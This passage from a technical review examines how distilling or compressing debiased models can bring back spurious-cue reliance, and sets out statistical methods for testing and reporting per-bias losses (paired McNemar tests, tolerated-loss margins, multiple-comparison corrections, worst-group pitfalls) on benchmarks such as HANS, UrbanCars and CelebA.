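| ERM | 97.8 | 83.2 | 86.5 | 29.3 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| Group DRO, both sets of labels | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |

Group DRO with labels for the background only cut the gap between average accuracy and accuracy on misleading backgrounds from 14.6 to 4.2 points, but the gap for misleading objects grew from 11.3 to 26.9. Accuracy where both cues were misleading rose by about ten points, so a developer who looked only at the worst group would have seen an improvement. Using labels for both cues avoided the trade-off between the two gaps but lowered average accuracy by about six points.

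Methods that infer the cue have a related problem, because networks learn different cues at different times. After one epoch on UrbanCars, an ERM model's predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6% of the time. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice with a one-epoch first stage reduced the background gap from 15.3 to 8.1 points but widened the object gap from 11.2 to 13.3. With a two-epoch first stage, the background gap grew to 23.3 and the object gap shrank to 5.3. Raza's method depends on a single early checkpoint, so it may also target one cue and miss another.

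Alavi reproduced the effect with real photographs of birds. Training with swapped backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark is misleading. Removing the watermark cue lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images with misleading backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the first change and to 85.8% with the second. None of these experiments involved compression, but a repair to a distilled student could have the same side effect.

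Li's group propose training one last layer per known cue, on images with that cue altered, and another on unaltered images. A small classifier estimates which kind of alteration an image resembles and weights the last layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, this reduced the gaps to 2.1 points for backgrounds, 2.7 for objects and 5.9 for both. The method needs a list of the cues but not cue labels for each image, and it adds few parameters, so it is a reasonable candidate for a student model.

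The causes should therefore affect different biases. A lack of capacity should do the most harm where the real feature is hard to compute and the cue is strong. Copied errors should appear in the groups where the teacher is weak, whichever cue is involved. Confident targets should matter most where the student can't learn many of the examples. Output matching should leave a student vulnerable only to cues that still predict the teacher's answer in the distillation data.

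### An order for the controls

The checks that take the least effort come first, and each one narrows the choice of later checks. Every comparison needs several seeds and a separate score for each bias.

1. **Examine the teacher.** Measure its accuracy and its average probability for the true label in each group, on held-out data. If it is already weak on the group where the student fails, copied errors are a likely cause.
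2. **Train the small network alone**, with the teacher's debiasing method. If it is about as weak as the distilled student, try a larger student or data with a weaker cue. If it is clearly more robust, distillation is doing harm and the next steps are worth the cost.
3. **Remove the true-label term.** This needs only a change of α to 1. If robustness returns, the labels were probably bringing back the cue.
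4. **Distil into a network of the teacher's size.** If the harm from distillation disappears, the mismatch between the two models matters, and step 5 comes next. If it remains, go to step 6. This is only a guide, since a larger student may also find the teacher's features more easily.
5. **Soften the teacher on examples the small network can't learn**, with random examples as the control. A gain only in the first case suggests that the teacher was too confident for this student.
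6. **Edit the cue in the distillation data**, with unedited new examples as the control. Inspect a sample of the edits by hand. When Alavi swapped the bird itself but kept the old label in 5% of the edited images, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% in a model protected only against backgrounds.
7. **Change the teacher's seed.** If the student's weak groups change with it, use per-group weights or train on the teacher's top labels.
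8. **Retest every known cue after a repair**, and record changes in the logits as well as in the predicted labels. In one of Alavi's experiments with eight overlapping shortcuts, changing one shortcut at a time so rarely altered a prediction that a test based on labels found none of them in three of five runs. A test based on logits found all eight.

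## Testing and reporting each bias separately

A developer who checks a student, before or after a repair, needs a separate result for each bias and a rule for which results are acceptable. The steps are:

1. List the bias types the model might rely on.
2. Choose a test set for each one, and split it by cue and correct label.
3. Set the largest acceptable loss for each bias.
4. Train several seeds of every model in the comparison.
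5. Run the models on the same test items and save every answer.
6. Report each change with its uncertainty.
7. Add averages and worst-group scores last.

The first three steps come before testing, because anyone who has seen the results can usually find a grouping or threshold under which the student passes.

### Choosing and splitting the test sets

The list should include cues that the developer never tried to remove, because reliance on one cue can grow when another becomes less useful, as it did on UrbanCars. A cue with no test set should stay on the list, marked as untested.

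The overall HANS score combines six tests, one for each combination of heuristic and correct label. Each test uses five templates. *Learning from others' mistakes* reports all six scores for two debiased versions of BERT, averaged over six runs. The table lists accuracy on entailments first, then on non-entailments. The last column is the mean of the six scores.

| Training | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | All of HANS |
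|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | 71.9 / 74.6 | 85.9 / 35.7 | 85.6 / 53.5 | 67.9 |
| Product of experts plus the ordinary loss | 90.2 / 66.0 | 97.0 / 18.0 | 96.3 / 40.1 | 67.9 |

The two models have the same HANS score. If a teacher behaved like the first and its student like the second, the overall score would not change, even though accuracy on subsequence non-entailments had fallen by 17.7 points.

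Splitting the results by label also shows whether a student is worse at telling the two answers apart or just predicts "entailment" more often. More frequent "entailment" predictions raise accuracy on entailment examples and lower it on the others, so averaging the two labels within each heuristic removes most of this effect. On these averages, the second model is 4.8 points better than the first on lexical overlap, 3.3 points worse on subsequences and slightly worse on constituents.

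As of December 2026, no one appears to have published HANS results broken down by heuristic for students distilled from debiased teachers. The closest results, like those above, are for full-sized models. This is a serious gap because HANS is the standard test for the most-studied text bias.

The training and distillation data should not include HANS-like sentences. McCoy and colleagues found that adding them raised HANS scores, but the models might simply have memorised the templates. When they left some templates out of training, the models improved on some of the omitted templates but still seemed to rely on the heuristics for others.

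### Setting a tolerated loss

A tolerated loss is the number of extra mistakes per hundred items that the developer will accept. It depends on how much harm a mistake does and how robust the teacher is. On HANS, a purely heuristic model scores 50% and an ordinary BERT scores less than 10 points higher, so a 5-point loss would remove more than half of BERT's advantage.

Developers rarely set such a limit. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed language model was equivalent to its original. None stated a margin in advance, and ten used only words such as "negligible". None released the individual answers for the relevant tasks. Eleven gave enough detail to check the size of the evaluation, and ten of those met Singh's approximate size requirement for a 2-point margin. A missing margin was therefore a more common problem than too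 few test items.

The number of items needed depends on how often the two models differ. Let p be the share of items that exactly one of them gets right, and m the tolerated loss. Then Singh's formula is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · p / m².

The constants give a 5% chance of passing a student whose true loss is m and an 80% chance of passing one that has lost nothing. Halving the tolerated loss quadruples the number of items needed.

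Singh applies the formula to two-sided claims, where the models must differ by less than m in either direction. Because the result must meet both limits, a test with these constants would confirm a true equivalence only 60% of the time. Reaching 80% takes about 39% more items. The formula is right for a developer who cares only about losses.

The next table rearranges the formula to show the smallest tolerated loss that some common test sets can support, assuming p is 20%.

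| Test group | Items | Smallest tolerated loss, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Blond men, CelebA | 180 | 8.3 |
| Waterbirds on land | 642 | 4.4 |
| PAWS-qqp | 677 | 4.3 |
| FEVER symmetric, either version | 712 | 4.2 |
| Entailments with negation, MNLI | 886 | 3.7 |

CelebA's standard test set has too few images of blond men for a developer to rule out a 3-point loss on that group. Doing so would take about 1,400 such images.

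### Seeds and correlated test items

Comparing one checkpoint of each model is enough to find out whether a particular student is worse than its teacher. Measuring the typical effect of a distillation method requires several seeds, with a separate teacher for each student so that the results also reflect differences between teachers.

Three seeds are often too few to compare a student with its teacher on a single bias. In the product-of-experts results above, accuracy on lexical-overlap non-entailments had a standard deviation of 10.5 points between runs. If teacher and student both vary that much, the 95% interval for the difference between their means is about ±24 points with three seeds each, ±14 with six and ±7 with twenty. On MNLI, where the standard deviation was 0.65, three seeds give ±1.5 points. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for discovering shortcuts in text classifiers,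 reports an even larger spread for product of experts on the same part of HANS, 18.9 points over three seeds, although the overall HANS score varied by only 4.1 points.

The cause is that HANS items tend to change together. Let c_i be 1 if a model gets item i right and 0 if it doesn't. Over repeated training runs, the variance of accuracy on N items is

Var(A) = (1/N²) · [ Σ_i Var(c_i) + Σ_{i≠j} Cov(c_i, c_j) ].

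The first sum is the noise from individual items, and it contributes less as the test set grows. The second sum is large when a model that gets one sentence right also tends to get similar sentences right, and adding more sentences of the same kind doesn't reduce its contribution. If every pair of items had a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 items would give only about as much precision as ten independent ones.

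Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, found that the second sum accounts for most of the instability. After adjusting for test set size, they found that BERT-base varied about 11 times as much between seeds on HANS as on MNLI. They recommend reporting both sums. Jordan found the opposite on ordinary test images, where fully trained networks made nearly independent errors from run to run.

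Correlated items also affect the confidence interval for a single checkpoint. An interval based on 5,000 HANS pairs describes how the model would do on more sentences from the same five templates. An interval that covers other sentence structures has to treat the template as the unit of analysis, and it is much wider because there are only five templates.

Researchers also have to decide in advance how they will choose a checkpoint. Zhou and colleagues found that scores on MNLI and SNLI rose and fell together during training (correlations above 0.95) but had little relation to scores on some of the specialised tests. Choosing the checkpoint with the best MNLI score therefore leaves that checkpoint's robustness partly to chance.

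Quantisation adds its own randomness, because many methods use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights. Singh compared two 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ, on eight combinations of model and benchmark. In five of them, changing only the text sample changed which method performed better.

### Comparing models on the same items

Even a single accuracy is uncertain when it is measured on a small group. BERT gets 64% of 886 MNLI entailments with negation right, which gives a standard error of √(0.64 × 0.36 / 886), or 1.6 points, and a 95% interval of about ±3 points.

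A comparison of two models can be more precise if both answer the same items. Suppose that a teacher gets 567 of the 886 right and its student 507:

| Invented counts | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher right | 447 | 120 |
| Teacher wrong | 60 | 259 |

Only the 180 items on which exactly one model is right carry information about the difference. The student lost 120 and gained 60, a net fall of 6.8 points. McNemar's test compares the two counts. With b items lost and c gained, the statistic is

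(b − c)² / (b + c) = 60² / 180 = 20.

If the two models were equally accurate, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and reach 20 or more about once in 130,000 comparisons. The standard error of the fall is √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N, which is 1.5 points here, so the 95% interval runs from 3.8 to 9.7 points. Treating the two scores as independent would widen the interval to between 2.2 and 11.3 points.

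*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact, one-sided version of this test for compressed language models. If the models are equally good, each changed item is as likely to be a loss as a gain, so b has the same distribution as the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The exact version is better when few items change.

Finding no significant difference between a student and its teacher doesn't show that the student is as good, because no difference will be significant if the test set is small enough. To pass a student, the developer should check that the upper end of the 90% confidence interval for its drop in performance from the teacher is below the largest drop they will tolerate. This amounts to a one-sided test at the 5% level.

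The report should give the number of items the compressed model lost (newly wrong) and gained (newly right), as well as the difference. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons of compressed and original models, and 145 of them had identical accuracy. In 128 of those, the two models got different items right. In the most extreme case, with 198 items, the compressed model lost 34 and gained 34. Some changes are unrelated to compression, however. When Kübler's group ran the same language model twice with the same settings, rounding in the hardware switched 1.3% of items between right and wrong.

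The models must also be scored by the same rule. In one of Singh's experiments, changing only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's text raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, from 23.2% to 56.6%.

To save computing time, Kübler and colleagues suggest sampling several answers to each item from the original model and dropping the items it always gets right or always gets wrong. On one benchmark, this nearly halved the number of items and kept 86–89% of those whose results changed after quantisation. The method is risky for a distilled student. A quantised model is a close copy of its original, but a much smaller network may fail on items that its teacher always gets right, and the method would remove those items.

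### Correcting for many comparisons

A developer who tests ten biases at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent and nothing has really changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests a p-value must be below 0.005 to count as significant. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real changes. It compares the smallest of k p-values with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, and stops at the first that isn't small enough. With five p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6, one change is significant under Bonferroni and two are under Holm.

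Corrections for multiple testing apply to claims about which biases changed. The claim that every bias is within its tolerated loss doesn't need one, because a student model with an excessive loss on one bias has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that bias. But a good student may fail by chance, since it must pass every test. If each of five independent tests has an 80% chance of passing a student that has lost nothing, the student passes all five only a third of the time. Raising its chance of passing all five to 80% takes nearly twice as many items per test.

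Kübler's group also propose three tests that combine several test sets into one decision:

- The pooled test adds up the lost and gained items from all the sets and applies McNemar's test once.
- The max-drop test takes the set with the largest fall, relative to its noise, and simulates how large the largest fall would be by chance.
- Fisher's method combines the separate p-values through −2 · Σ ln(p_i).

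The pooled test is a poor choice when robustness to different biases may change in opposite directions. If a student loses 120 items and gains 60 on one bias, and does the reverse on another, the pooled counts are 180 losses and 180 gains, so the statistic is zero. The max-drop test is designed to detect a loss on a single bias. For a version of Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights, the average over six benchmarks fell by 0.11 points. The pooled test gave p = 0.21, but the max-drop test gave p = 0.014.

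Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 5%, which they note only guarantees a false-alarm rate below 15%. Their best-known result, the detection of a loss of just 0.3 points, depends on this lenient rule because the p-values for that model were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076, all above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.017.

### Small groups and the lowest score

Worst-group accuracy can be very misleading when groups are tiny, as in the SCOTUS results of Gee and colleagues. Combining 11 legal topics with the political direction of the decision gives 22 groups. The test set has three conservative privacy cases, and two other groups have four cases each.

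Three of the smaller BERT models had a worst-group accuracy of 0%, and Gee and colleagues conclude that a model must be a certain minimum size to fit minority groups. But a model that is right 60% of the time would get every case wrong in a group of three 6.4% of the time (0.4³). When the other small groups are included, the chance that it scores 0% on at least one group is about 12%. If a model gets none of three cases right, the exact 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 0% to 71%.

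The zeros are averages over five seeds, so every seed had a group with no correct answers. That makes bad luck in training an unlikely explanation, but all five seeds were tested on the same few opinions, and three unusually hard ones would be enough to produce the zeros. Single cases also affect other scores. BERT with 80% of its attention heads pruned scored 33.3%, which is one case in three. A quantised version scored 3.34%, which is the average if four seeds scored zero and the fifth got one answer out of six correct.

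Even a paired test has too little power for a group this small. If a student loses five of 20 items and gains none, its accuracy falls by 25 points, but the two-sided exact p-value is 0.06. A developer should report the counts for such a group, leave it out of the worst-group score and look for more examples.

Larger groups have a milder version of the same problem, because the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be low partly by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on every group and each group has 100 test items, so each score has a standard error of 4 points. The lowest score will average about 76% with four groups and 73% with 16. A worst-group score on CivilComments would therefore tend to be lower with 16 groups than with four, even for a model that is equally accurate on every group. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) used simulations to show the same kind of error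 in several common measures of disparity between groups, all of which overstated the true disparity.

If a developer uses test scores to pick the teacher's worst group and then compares the two models on that group using the same scores, the student will tend to look better than it is relative to the teacher, because part of the teacher's low score was bad luck. Developers can avoid this by choosing the group from validation data and measuring both models on test data.

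### Measuring and limiting accuracy gaps

Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Act*, build a tolerated loss into compression itself. For a pruned network, they define the accuracy gap of group g as

Δ_g = (original model's accuracy on g) − (pruned model's accuracy on g),

with Δ for the same difference over the whole dataset. The excess accuracy gap is ψ_g = Δ_g − Δ, and training has to keep ψ_g ≤ ε for every group, where ε is the tolerance. If accuracy falls by 0.6 points overall and by 6.8 points on one group, that group's excess gap is 6.2 points.

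*Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (Tran, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compares how much loss increases in each group. Loss can rise when a model becomes less confident without making more mistakes, so a tolerance set in accuracy points is easier to interpret.

To enforce the limit, Hashemizadeh's group give each group a penalty weight λ_g, which starts at zero. After each batch of training examples, they update it to

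λ_g ← max(0, λ_g + η · (ψ_g − ε)),

where η is a step size. The weight grows as long as the group exceeds the tolerance and shrinks again once it doesn't. The network then trains on its usual loss plus the weighted penalties. Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the penalties use the change in loss instead. A batch may contain few members of a rare group, so the method estimates each group's accuracy from its most recent examples over several batches.

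The table shows the largest excess gap of any group, in points, on training data and then on test data.

| Dataset and groups | Weights pruned | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the constraint | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, race | 99% | 2.3 / 2.1 | 1.8 / 2.0 | 2 |
| UTKFace, race and gender | 90% | 10.0 / 3.1 | 1.0 / 2.3 | 3 |
| UTKFace, race and gender | 92.5% | 30.7 / 3.6 | 2.3 / 3.3 | 3 |
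| CIFAR-100, classes | 92.5% | 3.0 / 14.3 | 1.6 / 13.8 | 2 |

The constraint worked on the training data in every case but made little difference on the test data. Hashemizadeh's group acknowledge that neither their method nor the alternatives reliably limit the disparity on unseen data. A student that meets its limits in training therefore still needs a separate test on unseen data.

The test figure for CIFAR-100 may overstate the true gap, because it is the largest of 100 gaps, each based on 100 images. If 20% of the answers switched between right and wrong, chance alone would produce a largest excess gap of about 11 points, even if pruning had harmed every class equally.

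For a debiased student, limiting the plain gap Δ_g is safer than limiting the excess gap, because the excess gap, like the spurious gap, doesn't change when accuracy falls equally in every group.

### Averages, missing labels and unknown biases

A report that gives an average accuracy should also state how much weight each group has. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) is a collection of image datasets in which photographs are redrawn in different styles, so that style can serve as the cue. In its fairness benchmark, each kind of object appears mostly in one style during training, but the test set has equal numbers of each pairing of object and style. Suppose there are four kinds of object and four styles, which makes 16 groups, and the 12 rare groups keep 5% of their training images. A model that scores 95% on the four common groups and 55% on the rare ones averages 89.8% with the training mix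 and 65% with the test mix. A teacher's average and its student's can't be meaningfully compared if they use different mixes.

Some cues, such as negation words, have no labels but are easy to detect. Others require people to label examples, and filtering by the task label first saves work. Blond men make up 0.85% of CelebA's training images, so finding 100 of them in a random sample would take about 11,800 images. Among images labeled "blond", it would take about 1,750.

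Automatic labels for the cue can hide a failure in a rare group. CelebA has about 16 times as many blond women as blond men. If a gender classifier mistook 2% of the blond women for men, those women would make up about a quarter of the group labelled "blond men". A student that scored 55% on the real blond men and 91% on the mislabelled women would then appear to score about 64% on blond men. A person should therefore check the labels in the smallest groups.

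To look for unknown biases, a developer can start with the saved answers and collect the items that the teacher gets right and the student gets wrong. The developer splits these items at random into two halves and looks through the first half for a shared feature. Hooker's audit of compressed networks works on a similar principle. To test the suspected cue, the developer compares how often it appears in the second half and in the items that both models get right. Using the same items to find and confirm a cue would produce false discoveries, because any collection of mistakes has something in common. The developer can then edit the suspected cue and run the student again to see whether the cue affects its predictions. This procedure can miss cues that mislead the teacher and the student equally.

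### Stating what distillation lost

Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that researchers too often treat a student's score on the main task as proof that it has kept the abilities that made its teacher reliable. For an ability c, Wang defines the loss as the average difference between the two models' behaviour on inputs chosen to test c:

Δ_c = average over x in D_c of d_c(φ_c(T, x), φ_c(S, x)).

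Here T is the teacher, S is the student, D_c is the set of test inputs, φ_c is some observable behaviour, and d_c measures the difference between two behaviours. For a spurious cue, D_c could be the examples where the cue points to the wrong answer, and φ_c could be whether the model's answer is right. If d_c counted every difference, it would treat a student's corrections of its teacher's mistakes as losses, so losses and gains need to be counted separately here too.

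Wang proposes that papers on distillation include a short "Distillation Loss Statement", published in April 2026 as a template. It covers:

- the intended use and the main score
- the other abilities that matter for that use
- how the developer tried to preserve them, and on which difficult inputs they tested them
- which losses they found and which they didn't measure
- which losses they accept, and why
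- what users should conclude

Wang discusses several objections. One is that distillation is expected to give up some of the teacher's abilities, which Wang considers a reason to name the important losses. For a narrow, low-risk task, the main score may be enough, and Wang agrees that a very short statement would do. Measuring more abilities costs money, and different teams will measure them differently. Some teachers are available only through their answers, which rules out a complete comparison. Wang asks only that developers report what they can observe and acknowledge what they can't. Some differences from the teacher are improvements, so the statement should separate intended corrections from losses.

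One weakness of the proposal is that it sets no thresholds. Wang rightly argues that no single limit would suit every use, but a developer who sees the losses before deciding which are acceptable can justify almost anything. Wang's evidence that current reporting falls short includes a checklist of 50 papers, which Wang describes as representative and not a systematic review.

Singh's reporting standard fills much of this gap. It asks developers to declare a margin, run the paired test at that margin, report changed items beside the net difference, compare the number of items with the number required, and release the individual answers. Apart from choosing the margin, this mostly means publishing results the evaluation has already produced, so it adds little work.

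The following report combines the two ideas, using invented figures. A student passes a test if the whole 90% interval for its loss is below the tolerated loss, and fails if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise the result is undecided. The HANS intervals treat each template as one observation.

| Test | Items | Teacher | Distilled student | Student trained alone | Loss from teacher (90% interval) | Tolerated loss | Result |
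|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, training mix | 123,712 | 81.0 | 80.4 | 79.5 | 0.6 (0.4 to 0.8) | 1 | Pass |
| HANS lexical overlap, non-entailment | 5,000 | 66.0 | 70.0 | 62.0 | −4.0 (−5.9 to −2.1) | 3 | Pass |
| HANS subsequence, non-entailment | 5,000 | 36.0 | 35.0 | 33.0 | 1.0 (−0.5 to 2.5) | 3 | Pass |
| HANS constituent, non-entailment | 5,000 | 50.0 | 49.0 | 47.0 | 1.0 (−2.6 to 4.6) | 3 | Undecided |
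| HANS, all entailments | 15,000 | 88.0 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 0.5 (−0.4 to 1.4) | 3 | Pass |
| Negation words, entailment | 886 | 64.0 | 57.2 | 58.5 | 6.8 (4.3 to 9.2) | 4 | Fail |
| Wording of the hypothesis | None | – | – | – | – | 3 | Not tested |
| Mean of the five bias tests | – | 60.8 | 59.7 | 57.7 | 1.1 (0.2 to 1.9) | 3 | Pass |

The average passes easily because the gain on lexical overlap offsets more than half of the loss on negation. Checking the lowest score would also miss the failure, since both models score lowest on the subsequence test, where the score falls by only one point.

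The negation result is the invented example from earlier, with 120 items lost and 60 gained. The drop remains highly significant after correcting for five tests. The student trained alone is almost as weak on negation, at 58.5%, so the smaller size accounts for 5.5 of the 6.8 points lost, and the remaining 1.3 could be chance. A larger student, or training data with a weaker link between negation and contradiction, would be a better first fix than a new distillation loss. Narrowing the interval for the constituent result would take more sentence templates, because more sentences from the same five templates would barely help.
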